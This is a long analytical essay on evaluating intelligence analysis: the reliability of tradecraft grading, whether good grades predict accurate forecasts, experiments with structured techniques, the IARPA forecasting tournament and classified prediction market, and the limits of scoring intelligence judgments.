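Marcoci and colleagues ran the first published test of how consistently people apply the standards. They used reports from a University of Melbourne project, funded by the US intelligence agencies' research arm, that was building an online platform for group reasoning. People testing the platform had written the reports about invented intelligence problems, each of which came with all the information needed to solve it. In the first experiment, 41 postgraduate students in London graded 27 of these reports, with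 three students grading each one. The students were familiar with marking schemes but new to intelligence, and they had half an hour to study a simplified version of ODNI's grading guide.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between the papers rather than disagreement between the graders. By a common convention, a value below 0.40 is poor and 0.60 or more is good. The correlation for the students' total scores was only 0.29.

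In the second experiment, 36 other students spent 45 minutes in small groups agreeing on grades for a practice report, then graded alone. Agreement rose to 0.61. Marcoci and colleagues call this good news for the standards, but the figure is based on only ten reports, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.10 to 0.89. The researchers had also chosen reports on which the first group had agreed least, and unusually bad results tend to improve the second time anyway. The average gap between two graders' totals for these reports fell modestly, from 5.6 points to 4.1 on a scale of about 24.

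The Melbourne group then ran a larger test. Fifteen people who had research degrees in the humanities, or were studying for them, each graded 64 reports over four days. All had experience of marking essays, and they began with two hours of training. The researchers calculated how reliable the grades would be if an agency used one grader or averaged the scores of several:

| Number of graders | Intraclass correlation |
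|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

Averaging several graders' scores helps because one grader's harshness or odd reading of a standard partly cancels another's. If a single grader's reliability is r, the usual formula for the reliability of the average of n graders' scores is nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). With r = 0.366 and three graders, this gives 0.63, close to the 0.61 the researchers measured.

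The graders hardly agreed about the use of pictures and charts. Dropping that standard raised the figure for three graders to 0.76, about the same gain as adding three more graders would have brought.

Van Gelder, whose group ran the test, points out that ODNI also uses three people per paper. But its graders, like the DIA's, discuss their scores instead of averaging them. Discussion might make grades more reliable than averaging, or it might let the more confident grader decide the score. The experiment did not compare the two methods, and it did not use experienced intelligence graders or real papers. Experienced graders may be more consistent, but real papers are harder to judge than self-contained puzzles.

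A manager should therefore not reward or criticise an analyst based on grades from a single grader. An agency that compares hundreds of papers from one year to the next can tolerate more disagreement between graders over each paper, because random errors largely cancel. But the comparison would be misleading if all the graders had become more generous, which is one reason to be cautious about Fingar's trend.

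These experiments also show little about how analysts use the standards when they write. The National Intelligence University (2024) lists guiding analysis and grading it as separate purposes, and two analysts could follow the same standard and produce very different papers.

### Whether high grades reflect good reasoning

Graders can agree and still be wrong about which papers are well reasoned. The box-ticking that van Gelder's graders complained about might increase agreement, since graders can easily agree on whether a paper includes a given section.

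Afterwards, the fifteen graders described what had bothered them. One recalled a report that scored very well for its clear message even though it did not address the question. Another noticed that a report could lose more marks for explaining a probability badly than for not explaining it at all. Van Gelder thinks graders are most tempted to look for superficial signs when applying a standard takes hard thought. For example, to judge whether an analyst has properly separated information from assumptions, a grader must work out what she has assumed, which takes much more effort than checking that she has labelled something as an assumption.

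There is no accepted measure of good reasoning to check the grades against. Marcoci and colleagues instead used ratings by members of the Melbourne team, who knew the problems well and largely agreed with one another. The London students' grades correlated with these ratings at 0.29 in the first experiment and 0.61 after the practice session, so trained graders recognized much of what the team valued.

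That is encouraging, but the team members might also like tidy reports, as the students did. The invented problems had correct answers, so the researchers could perhaps have checked whether the highly graded reports were correct, but they left accuracy for a later study.

The researchers tried combining the scores with the kind of rule van Gelder favours, which sets minimum requirements for each overall grade, with the strictest on evidence and reasoning. In the second experiment, the resulting grades had a correlation of 0.51 with the team's ratings, compared with 0.61 when the scores were simply added. The rule seems more sensible than addition, but it did not perform better, though with so few reports the difference may be due to chance.

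*The IC Rating Scale as a Measure of Analytic Rigor*, by Luke Thorburn, van Gelder and others, later applied the scale to fictional reports by professional analysts and members of the public. The average score was 10.2 out of 24, according to *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts* (Manger and van der Weide, 2025). That average could mean that the reports were poor or that the graders were strict, and by itself it does not show whether the scale measures reasoning.

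Van Gelder would consider having graders start with full marks instead and deduct some for each flaw they find, so that an expert wouldn't have to confirm every virtue on a long list. In *What might an alternative to the ODNI Rating Scale look like?* (2019), he suggests that software could direct graders to the flaws common in each type of paper. His group has since worked on a flaw-finding method called the Reasoning Stress Test. Deducting marks should be quicker, and a section of empty alternatives would no longer earn points just for being there. But a grader who doesn't know the subject may miss the most serious flaw and leave a bad paper with full marks.

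### Grades and accuracy in 105 Dutch forecasts

Even a perfect measure of reasoning might not predict accuracy, because good reasoning from false information can lead to a false conclusion. Manger and van der Weide tested the connection by grading old forecasts and checking what had happened.

The researchers used reports from a four-week course that the Dutch armed forces require their intelligence analysts to take. The trainees, both military and civilian, wrote about real security questions using only open sources. Of the 248 reports in the archive, 92 were purely descriptive, with no forecast. The researchers removed these and others they could not score, including 30 whose forecast deadlines had not yet passed, which left 105 reports.

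The researchers graded each report on seven of the nine ICD 203 standards, for a maximum of 21 points. They left out visual information, and also consistency with earlier judgments because there were none. They changed the accuracy standard to measure whether the analyst had described the key factors behind a forecast, because otherwise they would have been using accuracy to predict accuracy. For the Brier scores, they converted each verbal probability to the middle of the range that the Dutch forces assign to it, so "likely" became 75 per cent.

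Reports with better tradecraft scores tended to have better Brier scores. The rank correlation between the two was −0.36, negative because lower Brier scores are better. This was statistically significant but fairly weak, with tradecraft accounting for about 13 per cent of the variation in the reports' accuracy rankings.

The connection looks stronger if one asks only whether the forecast was on the right side of even odds. The effect size was −0.50, which Manger and van der Weide class as large. If one picked a correct forecast and a wrong one at random, the correct one would come from the report with the better tradecraft score about three times in four. Even so, roughly a quarter of the successful forecasts came from reports with poor tradecraft.

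Twenty-five of the reports gave an even chance, and these also had lower tradecraft scores than the successful forecasts. The events they covered happened only 28 per cent of the time, so "even chance" was often the wrong estimate. Some of these trainees may have chosen it because they had not done enough work to support a different estimate. An editor might reasonably ask for the reasons behind a 50 per cent forecast.

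Four of the seven standards had no significant correlation with the Brier scores: sourcing, distinguishing information from assumptions, alternatives and relevance. Three of these are among the four tradecraft standards that Congress wrote into law in 2004, which is awkward for the reformers. The standards may still be useful. Almost all the reports did poorly on sourcing, for instance, so there was little variation in sourcing scores to compare with the differences in accuracy.

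There are several reasons to be careful with the overall result too:

- Talented trainees may write better papers and also make better forecasts. If so, teaching a weaker trainee to write a better paper would not necessarily improve her forecasts.
- The year 2021 may account for part of the correlation. Trainees that year had the lowest tradecraft scores, averaging 6.7 compared with 8.2 overall, and 45 per cent of their forecasts were wrong. Manger and van der Weide suspect that events were harder to predict that year, which would have nothing to do with tradecraft.
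- The researchers graded the reports before they looked up the outcomes, but the events were already past and many had presumably been in the news. Knowing how a story ended can make an argument look better or worse.

One weakness of the study could instead mean that the true correlation is stronger than −0.36. Two people did the grading, and after a trial showed that they agreed well, they divided most of the reports between them. The Melbourne results suggest that one person's grades contain a lot of noise, which tends to make a real correlation look weaker.

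The trainees were also not very good forecasters. Their average Brier score was 0.185, barely better than the roughly 0.19 they would have scored by stating the base rate every time. The study is therefore evidence that tradecraft separates better novice forecasters from worse ones, at least when they use public information. Manger and van der Weide leave open how far this finding applies to real intelligence reports.

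### Tests of structured techniques

To find out whether tradecraft improves accuracy, researchers need to assign some people to use it and others not to. They have done this mainly with structured analytic techniques, step-by-step methods meant to make an analyst's reasoning visible and reduce bias. ICD 203 requires analysts to use reasoning techniques that "reveal and mitigate bias", and agencies often teach structured techniques for this purpose.

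The best-known structured technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses, developed by Richards Heuer at the CIA. An analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. She marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation, then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. This is meant to stop her from collecting support for her first guess.

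In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 working analysts to use this technique or not on an invented problem whose correct probabilities could be calculated. The analysts trained in the technique did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate.

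*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses with analysts who used no particular method. Those who used the technique were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaging them across analysts reduced the typical error by 61 per cent. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) again found that the technique did not improve accuracy. The two papers share authors and use similar tasks, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

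The results may be poor partly because the simplest version of the table leaves out how strongly the evidence favours one explanation over another. Suppose Karsava's army is preparing either a coup or an exercise, and an analyst puts the chance of a coup at 10 per cent. She then learns that the tank brigade has cancelled all leave. This is consistent with both explanations, so under the table's rules it should not change her estimate. But if armies cancel leave before 90 per cent of coups and only 10 per cent of exercises, she should raise her estimate to 50 per cent.

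Marcoci and colleagues summarise two broader objections to structured techniques, made by Welton Chang and others. One is that correcting a bias may produce the opposite one. For example, the Canadian analysts in Mandel and Barnes's study were already underconfident, so a technique that made them doubt themselves more would have made their forecasts worse. The other is that breaking a judgment into many small steps gives analysts more chances to make mistakes, which can build up.

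The evidence on other techniques is sparse. Marcoci and colleagues cite Stephen Coulthart's review of the twelve techniques in a US government primer. Researchers had studied only six of them. Credible studies existed for only three, and just one of those had consistently proved effective.

In a 2016 review for RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, Artner, Girven and Bruce found that the agencies had no systematic way of evaluating whether structured techniques worked. In a small pilot study of real intelligence papers, those that used the techniques generally covered a wider range of possible outcomes and implications. Wider coverage should raise a paper's grades for alternatives and relevance, but in the Dutch study neither grade was associated with better forecasts.

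Dhami and Careless (2021) report that, in earlier research, working analysts did not routinely follow a logical order of work, and their training and experience were unrelated to their performance. If analysts skip steps, disappointing experimental results may reflect the training more than the technique. But an agency still has to judge a technique by how its analysts will actually use it.

### Disasters too rare for an experiment to detect

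Defenders of the standards could reply that these studies measure the wrong benefit. The reforms followed two intelligence failures, September 11 and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. The standards might be worth having if they prevented one such failure in a generation, even if they did not make the average forecast more accurate.

The statistics partly support them. If one important paper in 200 contained a disastrous error, and good tradecraft halved that rate, 105 reports would contain an average of about 0.5 such errors without the standards and 0.25 with them. Most studies of that size would therefore find none either way. Researchers would need about 9,400 papers written under the standards and as many written without them to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and no agency is likely to run that experiment.

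The same reasoning might explain why sourcing did not matter in the Dutch study. The trainees worked from public material, and good sourcing may matter most when a secret source is lying. An informant known as Curveball was arguably the main source for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. Before the Iraq war, an American official who had met him raised doubts about him. A standard requiring analysts to describe their sources' credibility could have alerted readers to those doubts.

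But a standard might not have been enough. A manager on the CIA's Iraq task force replied to him that the war would happen "regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say". John Gentry, a critic of ODNI's reforms, argues that failures of analysis did not cause either Pearl Harbor or September 11, which would mean that better papers could not have prevented them.

The argument about rare disasters also has a weakness, because its supporters could use it to defend almost any rule. Disasters are rare, so a long gap between them would prove little. Researchers could test the argument indirectly by making the rare error common. They could invent a case with a lying informant, give it to several hundred analysts, and require half of them, chosen at random, to follow the sourcing standard. If that half caught the lie no more often than the others, the argument that the standard protects against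 disaster would be much weaker.

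## Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets in US intelligence

ODNI's graders don't score papers for accuracy, but in the 2010s ODNI funded a very large test of forecasting accuracy. Its research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), ran a public tournament to find out what makes forecasts more accurate. IARPA and ODNI's grading group, Analytic Integrity and Standards, also opened a prediction market on the agencies' classified network. The tournament and the market both produced good forecasts, but the agencies used almost none of them in their papers for policymakers.

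### How the ACE tournament worked

The tournament, called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), ran from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams answered the same questions about world events and competed to give the most accurate probabilities. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the tournament.

Every question needed a deadline and an answer nobody could dispute. Forecasters had to predict, for example, whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011, and whether the price of Brent crude would pass $115 a barrel by a given date. In Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of 'Superforecasters'*, Steven Rieber, who managed the programme for IARPA, gives an example of what had to be left out. The agencies' annual threat assessment predicted growing "friction" between China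 and Taiwan, which policymakers care about but nobody can score.

IARPA used the original form of the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for every possible answer and so runs from 0 to 2. A 75 per cent forecast that comes true scores 0.125, twice its score on the 0-to-1 scale. Forecasters could revise their forecasts until a question closed, so their score was the average over all the days it was open.

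*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, by the research consultancy Arb (2022), describes a flaw in the daily average. Suppose a question asks whether two countries will sign a treaty within 100 days, and closes early if they do. A forecaster knows that they will sign tomorrow or not at all, and she puts the chance at 10 per cent. If they sign, today's forecast determines her whole score. If they don't, it counts for only a hundredth of her score, and she can forecast zero on the other 99 days. She therefore gets the best expected score by forecasting 92 per cent today. Few real questions are this extreme, but the rule rewarded forecasters for overstating the chance of anything that would close a question early.

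### What each method added

Mellers and Tetlock recruited their forecasters through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 of them made on 199 events in the first two years. These volunteers were unrepresentative of the public, since all had at least a bachelor's degree and had sat through about two hours of tests, and almost two-thirds had done some postgraduate study. The researchers randomly assigned them to different kinds of training, and to work alone, alone but able to see others' forecasts, or in teams of about 15.

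The more successful training course was in probability. Forecasters learned to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for errors such as wishful thinking. Tetlock and Dan Gardner say in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the course took only about an hour but improved accuracy by roughly 10 per cent over a year. Because the researchers assigned the training at random, the improvement is unlikely to reflect a difference in talent.

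Working in teams helped more. Team members shared articles and questioned one another's reasoning, and according to Tetlock and Gardner, they were 23 per cent more accurate in the first year than people working alone.

After each year, the project's researchers also put the top 2 per cent of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, in teams together. In the first year this group had an average Brier score of 0.25 on the 0-to-2 scale, compared with 0.37 for everyone else. Some of that gap must have been luck, because the researchers picked the group for its scores. But about 70 per cent of superforecasters kept their status the following year, which would be almost impossible if luck explained most of the gap. It is harder to say how much selection improved accuracy after that, because the new superforecasters also gained talented and hard-working teammates.

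Mellers and colleagues found that the best forecasters reasoned better about patterns, knew more about politics and were more open-minded. They also spent longer on each question and updated their forecasts more often. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives a correlation of 0.64 between accuracy and a model that combines these traits and habits with training and teamwork. The model therefore accounts for about 41 per cent of the variation in forecasters' accuracy.

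Lastly, the project combined the individual forecasts. Its most successful algorithm took recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with better records, and moved the result closer to 0 or 100 per cent. The last step can help when forecasters have different information. If four people each start at 50 per cent, each learn a different fact that points to a coup, and each arrive at 70 per cent, their average is 70. But someone who knew all four facts, and could treat them as independent, would put the chance at 97 per cent. If the four had all read the same newspaper article, 70 would be right. The researchers used past questions to work out how far to move the average. The algorithms did little to improve superforecasters' predictions, perhaps because the superforecasters had already shared what they knew.

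These gains overlap, so they cannot be added together. IARPA had asked the teams to beat the combined forecast of a control group by 20 per cent in the first year and 50 per cent by the fourth. Good Judgment passed the fourth-year target in the first year. Eva Chen, who worked for a rival team before joining the winners, told Popular Science that her old team concentrated on clever mathematics, while Good Judgment started with the people and applied the mathematics afterwards.

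### A prediction market on a classified network

In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency announced a market in political forecasts, then cancelled it a day later amid controversy. The Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which opened in 2010, was restricted to people with access to the classified network. They traded in points because betting money on events they worked on would have created conflicts of interest.

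Suppose an analyst can buy a share that pays 100 points if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by June, and nothing otherwise. A price of 60 points implies a 60 per cent chance of a test. An analyst who thinks the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, which raises the price.

In a market with few users, someone who wants to buy may find nobody willing to sell, so this one used an automated trader that always offered a price and adjusted it after every trade. Under its formula, an analyst who moves the probability from p to q receives b × ln(q/p) points if the event happens and b × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it does not, where b is a fixed number set by the operators. If b is 100 and she raises the price from 50 to 60 per cent, she gains 18 points if the event happens and loses 22 if it does not. If she believes the chance is 60 per cent, she can expect to gain about 2 points. She would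 expect a small loss if she raised the price to 70 per cent instead, so she does best to stop at the probability she believes.

The design seems sensible. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) reports an experiment with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, in which markets with this kind of automated trader were more accurate than those where people traded only with one another.

Questions for the market had to be written carefully. A typical question might be whether, before a certain date, two armed groups would have a "lethal confrontation", defined as at least 100 deaths within a week, with at least ten on each side. Although the market was secret, its administrators usually settled the answer from BBC News, Reuters or *The Economist*.

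By the time the market closed, about 4,300 people had made an estimated 190,000 forecasts, an average of roughly 44 each. Several hundred took part regularly. Participants chose their own questions, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa could bet on the Russian rouble.

### Where the 30 per cent claim came from

The tournament is best known for the claim that amateurs with an internet connection beat professional analysts with secret information by about 30 per cent. The claim first appeared in November 2013 in David Ignatius's Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed*. Citing an unnamed participant in the project, Ignatius wrote that its top forecasters had done about 30 per cent better than the average for analysts who could read intercepted communications. He did not say which forecasts the participant had compared.

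The study that people usually cite in support came later. Seth Goldstein of IARPA and his colleagues compared the Good Judgment Project with the classified market on 139 questions, which ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The project's best method was 34.7 per cent more accurate than the market. Ignatius can't have based his column on the full results, because fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when it appeared. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, wonder whether he saw data from the year before.

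The 34.7 per cent figure also differs from the column's comparison, because it compares the project's most accurate algorithm, which drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters, with the market price. It does not show how any individual volunteer compared with any individual analyst. The study also did not include a group made up only of superforecasters, although some of the project's researchers later wrote that superforecasters had won by roughly 30 per cent.

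Much of the gap seems to come from how the two sides combined their forecasts. Arb reports that the project's volunteers did about as well as the analysts when they also used a prediction market, but that the simple average of their forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. The algorithm therefore moved the volunteers from behind the analysts to ahead of them, which is strong evidence for aggregation but weak evidence that amateurs forecast better than professionals. Goldstein and his colleagues also chose the algorithm after seeing the results, which favours it slightly, though they said several others were within 2 per cent.

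It is still striking that people without secret information did as well as people who had it. But the outcomes could be determined from newspaper reports, and secret information may be least useful on such questions. The analysts were also often forecasting outside their own subjects. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well a specialist with good sources would do on the question she works on every day.

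### Comparing the market with written reports

Even a perfect comparison between the two crowds would leave out the analysts' normal work of writing reports. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) tried to include this work. They turned statements from 41 well-regarded multi-agency reports from 2012 to 2014 into 99 questions for the classified market.

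The reports gave their forecasts in words, so Stastny and Lehner asked five experienced analysts to convert them to probabilities. Each analyst first gave her own probability for an event. She then read the report and estimated what probability it implied, ignoring her own opinion. Next she adjusted that estimate for anything that had happened since publication. Finally, she gave her own probability again.

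The market's probabilities were off by an average of 30 percentage points, and those inferred from the reports by 42. The market's questions were posted between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out, so its users had more recent news, which could explain their greater accuracy. But in that case the market's advantage should have been larger after longer delays, and it was smaller. Adjusting for later events reduced the reports' average error only from 42 to 39 points.

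Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, went back to the same data and calculated Brier scores, here on the 0-to-1 scale:

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' inference from the report | 0.252 |
| The same inference, adjusted for later events | 0.238 |
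| Readers' own, after reading the report | 0.150 |

Before reading the reports, individual readers did as well as the market. Afterwards they seemed to do slightly better, although that difference could be chance. Their inferences from the reports, however, were no better than answering 50 per cent every time, which would have scored 0.25.

Mandel thinks the readers' inferences reflect their own opinions more than the reports. The readers had just written down their own forecasts, which are hard to set aside, and those forecasts had a correlation of 0.52 with their inferences. The readers who forecast best also inferred the most accurate forecasts from the reports. That pattern is weak evidence because there were only five readers, and some correlation is natural when readers and authors follow the same events. But if the results depend on who reads the reports, the method can't show what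 the reports' authors believed.

Lehner and Stastny published a reply, and their original article already contains a partial defence, which is that policymakers also have to work out what a report means. On 22 of the 83 questions that more than one reader answered, the readers' inferences were at least 50 percentage points apart. If experienced analysts disagree that much about a report, its forecasts will be of little use to a busy official, whatever its authors meant.

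The reports had some value beyond their forecasts. In 37 cases, a reader moved her probability in the opposite direction from the report's apparent conclusion. One started at 60 per cent, took the report to imply 75, and went down to 25. The change made the reader more accurate in 32 of the 37 cases. In those 32, she probably used the report's account of what was driving events to reach a better conclusion than the report's.

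Mandel proposes a trial in which analysts or small teams would answer the market's questions in their usual way, some using ODNI's seven standard terms for probability and others using numbers. He says the trial would be easy to design but that the agencies rarely allow such tests.

### Why the agencies did not adopt it

One of the 25 officials interviewed for *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) said that analysts cited the prediction market in only ten to twenty finished reports in all the time it ran. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to put forecasts like the tournament's into a report, although the agencies did circulate the Good Judgment training course.

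The market closed because no office would keep it. As one interviewee put it, "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible." The National Intelligence Council took it over, then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that their job was to develop new methods, not to run a permanent service. The money ran out in 2020.

Samotin and colleagues sorted the interviewees' answers into five possible obstacles. Sixty per cent mentioned bureaucratic politics, 56 per cent a lack of interest among decision-makers, and 48 per cent ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8 per cent said the platforms were hard to use, and only 8 per cent said their methods were hard to understand.

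The bureaucratic obstacles were partly about status. A junior analyst can move a market's price as easily as her boss can. The market also keeps a record, and one interviewee could see why middle managers would be apprehensive, "because it would create accounts of where they were inaccurate". Individual analysts had little to gain from citing the market. One analyst who had never used the forecasts said he had thought the market was for people who were bored and "did not have an actual job".

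The forecasts were also hard to use in written reports. Analysts must document the basis for their judgments, and a market price comes without sources or reasons. One interviewee said analysts might have used the market more if they had been able to cite it under those rules. When asked what a report should include alongside a crowd's forecast, most interviewees wanted information about the method, and several wanted to know who was in the crowd or what evidence they had. This suggests the lack of an explanation mattered more than the 8 per cent figure implies.

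Samotin and colleagues consider senior officials' lack of interest the most basic problem. If a senior official had asked to see the crowd's forecast in every briefing, analysts would have had a reason to supply it. That is plausible, but their evidence shows what insiders would try next better than it shows what went wrong. They based the percentages largely on answers to a question about how to make new programmes permanent. They also found most interviewees through earlier forecasting projects or their own research contacts, so they may have missed people who thought the market was a bad idea.

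Some officials were uninterested for reasons that a powerful sponsor would not have changed. One interviewee said that most major decisions do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 per cent. Another thought the designers had tried to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Whether greater accuracy is useful depends on the probability at which an official would decide differently. The market's operators do not seem to have asked officials for these thresholds, so they could not have said which of their questions were worth an official's time.

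Most interviewees wanted to require analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. This rule would at least have shown policymakers where analysts and the crowd differed. Opponents feared that analysts would treat it as a formality.

### Public platforms and Britain's Cosmic Bazaar

IARPA continued to fund research after ACE. One programme combined human forecasters with machines, another studied forecasts of what would have happened under different conditions, and a third, REASON, uses AI to suggest improvements to analysts' reasoning as they write.

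Crowd forecasting moved mostly to public websites. Good Judgment runs one that is open to anyone, and uses it partly to recruit superforecasters. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked the public questions that would have suited the classified market, such as whether Nicolás Maduro would still be president of Venezuela on 11 January 2025. Of the 18 interviewees who gave Samotin and colleagues an opinion, half preferred an unclassified platform and a third wanted both classified and unclassified ones. A public site can attract more people, and any official can read it. But its forecasters have no secret information, and its questions can reveal what worries the government.

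Outside organisations have kept urging the agencies to try again. Stratman, Patel and Scannell, writing in MITRE's *Intelligence After Next*, called on them to adopt a large forecasting platform, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* made the case to ODNI in December 2024. Samotin's interviewees also suggested ODNI most often as the host. ODNI has since been cutting staff, which makes it a less likely sponsor. As of October 2026, the agencies do not appear to have announced a replacement for the classified market.

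Britain started its own platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020, the year the American market lost its funding. About a year later it had more than 10,000 forecasts from 1,300 people in 41 government departments and several allied countries, with about 200 regular users and 30 to 40 questions open at a time. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* says the users include diplomats, intelligence professionals and academics of varying seniority, who forecast anonymously. That removes one of the American managers' worries, because a junior official can disagree with a senior one without either knowing it. Users may rely only on public information, so people from many departments can take part without access to secrets. These figures show that officials will take part, but they don't show that policymakers will see the forecasts. Thousands of people took part in the American market,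 and almost none of its forecasts reached a policymaker.

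## Whether questions that can be scored stand in for those that matter

The tournament and the classified market could use only questions whose answers everyone would accept. Critics of accuracy as a standard think such questions are seldom the important ones. For example, a grader can check a forecast of how many Chinese aircraft will fly near Taiwan this year, but a president would rather know whether China's leaders have decided to take the island and what might change their minds.

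About 60 per cent of the judgments in the Canadian reports were plain forecasts, and Mandel and Barnes managed to score 39 per cent of all the judgments. Lowenthal and Marks therefore seem to overstate their case when they write that "very little in intelligence is a specific point prediction." They think much of it concerns longer-term decisions and trends, so years may pass before anyone knows whether it was correct. But they also cite a review by Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of central intelligence, which found that American intelligence had called events correctly about three times in four, so those calls could be checked. Kerr thought usefulness to policymakers was a better test than counting calls, however, and the judgments that nobody can score may be the ones policymakers need most.

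### Puzzles and mysteries

Treverton divides intelligence questions into puzzles and mysteries. In Riehle's summary, a puzzle has a clear answer that someone can check, and a mystery does not. The range of a missile is a puzzle, but whether a leader will order an invasion he has not yet decided on is a mystery, because no stolen document could contain the answer. Treverton wrote that "for the mysteries of intelligence, measures of effectiveness are elusive".

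The early American reviews of past estimates partly support him. In *How good is your batting average?*, Marchio (2016) quotes Kent's view that his office did better with quantities, such as economic growth or the date of a new weapon, than with "less tangible things".

A question can be hard to predict but easy to score. A grader needs an outcome that eventually becomes visible, and many mysteries have one. If an analyst gives a date for a possible invasion, everyone will know by then whether it has happened. A puzzle may stay unsolved. When Kent's reviewers went back to the estimates of Soviet guided missiles, they had so little new evidence that they could not tell whether the estimates were right.

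Some questions that can be scored do not stand in for those that matter. Friedman and Zeckhauser mention the 2007 estimate on Iran, whose key judgments covered when Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme, whether it had restarted it and how much fissile material it had imported. Those are puzzles, with answers in Iranian files. Whether Iran will test a weapon within five years is a mystery, but seismographs would probably settle it. A president may most want to know what would persuade Iran's leaders never to build one, but there is no date by which that question will be settled. An agency can check whether its analysts' answers to such a question are consistent and whether the analysts agree, but consistent answers on which all the analysts agree could still be wrong.

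### Questions that nobody asked

In a 1958 study, Abbot Smith reviewed hundreds of judgments from the estimates on the Soviet Union and found most of them sound, but he listed three errors that he called "truly serious". His office had failed to foresee how Soviet policy would change after Stalin's death, the Soviet move into the Middle East in late 1955, and the upheavals in Eastern Europe in late 1956, which it had not even hinted were possible.

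Like the British count of 1951, a tally of the office's right and wrong forecasts would have left these errors out, because the office had made no forecast to score. It could have had an excellent Brier score for 1956 and still missed the Hungarian uprising. Such omissions seem a more serious problem for judging analysis by accuracy than mysteries are.

A question about an uprising in Hungary would have been easy to score, but nobody thought to ask it. An agency could ask policymakers or analysts from other offices to write a list of questions each year, and require the office to give odds on all of them. Those people might have shared the office's assumption that little would change in the Soviet bloc, though. Broad questions would have helped, because it takes less imagination to ask whether Soviet troops will fight anywhere in Eastern Europe than to ask about Budapest.

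### Warnings that prevent what they foretell

In 2018 General Martin Herem, the new commander of the Estonian Defence Forces, reportedly told his chief of intelligence, "Failure is written into your job description". If the chief warned of war, the forces would mobilise, and if no war followed, people would blame him for a false alarm, even if the mobilisation had deterred the enemy. They would also blame him if war came and he had given no warning. Riehle, who tells the story, calls a warning that prevents what it foretells a "self-negating prophecy".

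Scoring has the same problem that Herem described with blame. Suppose the chief correctly puts the chance of an attack at 40 per cent if Estonia does nothing, and mobilising would cut it to 5 per cent. If governments mobilised after 100 such warnings, about five attacks would follow instead of forty, and the chief would look badly calibrated, while an equally good analyst whose government ignored him would look well calibrated. Mobilising can also provoke an attack, in which case a warning that helped cause the war would score well.

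Kent's reviewers found cases in which American policy may have helped make a prediction wrong. A 1955 estimate had suggested that Brazil would move further to the left, but the country kept to a moderate course, which the reviewers attributed partly to the army's influence and partly to American economic aid. In their study of the estimates on India, they wrote that some predictions might have been good when the analysts made them, but that Washington had then sharply changed its policy, "perhaps even because of" an estimate.

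One answer is to make the forecast conditional on what the government does. The Estonian chief would record 40 per cent if the army stays in barracks and 5 per cent if it mobilises. If the government mobilises, a grader can pool the 5 per cent forecast with others like it, but, as with Kendall's contingent predictions, nobody can check the 40 per cent or the 35-point difference that justified mobilising.

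Writing both numbers down still helps, because without them an intelligence service can excuse any false alarm by claiming that it frightened the enemy off. A chief who wrote beforehand that mobilising would make little difference cannot use that excuse.

There is also sometimes evidence of what would have happened. Police who break up a terrorist plot may find the explosives, and an enemy's archives may one day reveal a cancelled order to attack. For common dangers, such as break-ins to government computer networks, an agency could compare cases just above and just below the level of risk at which officials act. If officials add protection whenever the estimated risk reaches 20 per cent, networks rated at 19 and 21 per cent should otherwise be much alike, so any difference in how many suffer break-ins would be mostly due to the protection. Invasions of a country such as Estonia are too rare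 for this method.

### How much analysis is too unclear to score

A lot of analysis is hard to score simply because it is vaguely worded. In March 1950 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee considered when the Soviet Union might be ready to risk a major war, and thought war unlikely before 1952. Anyone could check that two years later, but Riehle points out that the rest of the assessment had no time limit and could have applied to the whole Cold War.

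ODNI's 2016 review of papers from the 2015 fiscal year gives some idea of how common this is. Riehle reports that 87 per cent of the intelligence community's "future judgments" and about 56 per cent of the Office of Naval Intelligence's "products" tested accurate, but that 45 per cent of "all judgments" were unclear.

These may be percentages of three different things. One product can contain several judgments, and "all judgments" could mean the naval office's or the whole community's. It might also include judgments about the present. Riehle's summary does not settle this, and the meaning of the figures depends on it:

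- If 45 per cent of the community's forecasts were unclear and the graders set them aside, the 87 per cent applies only to the remaining 55. The graders would then have confirmed about 48 per cent of all the forecasts.
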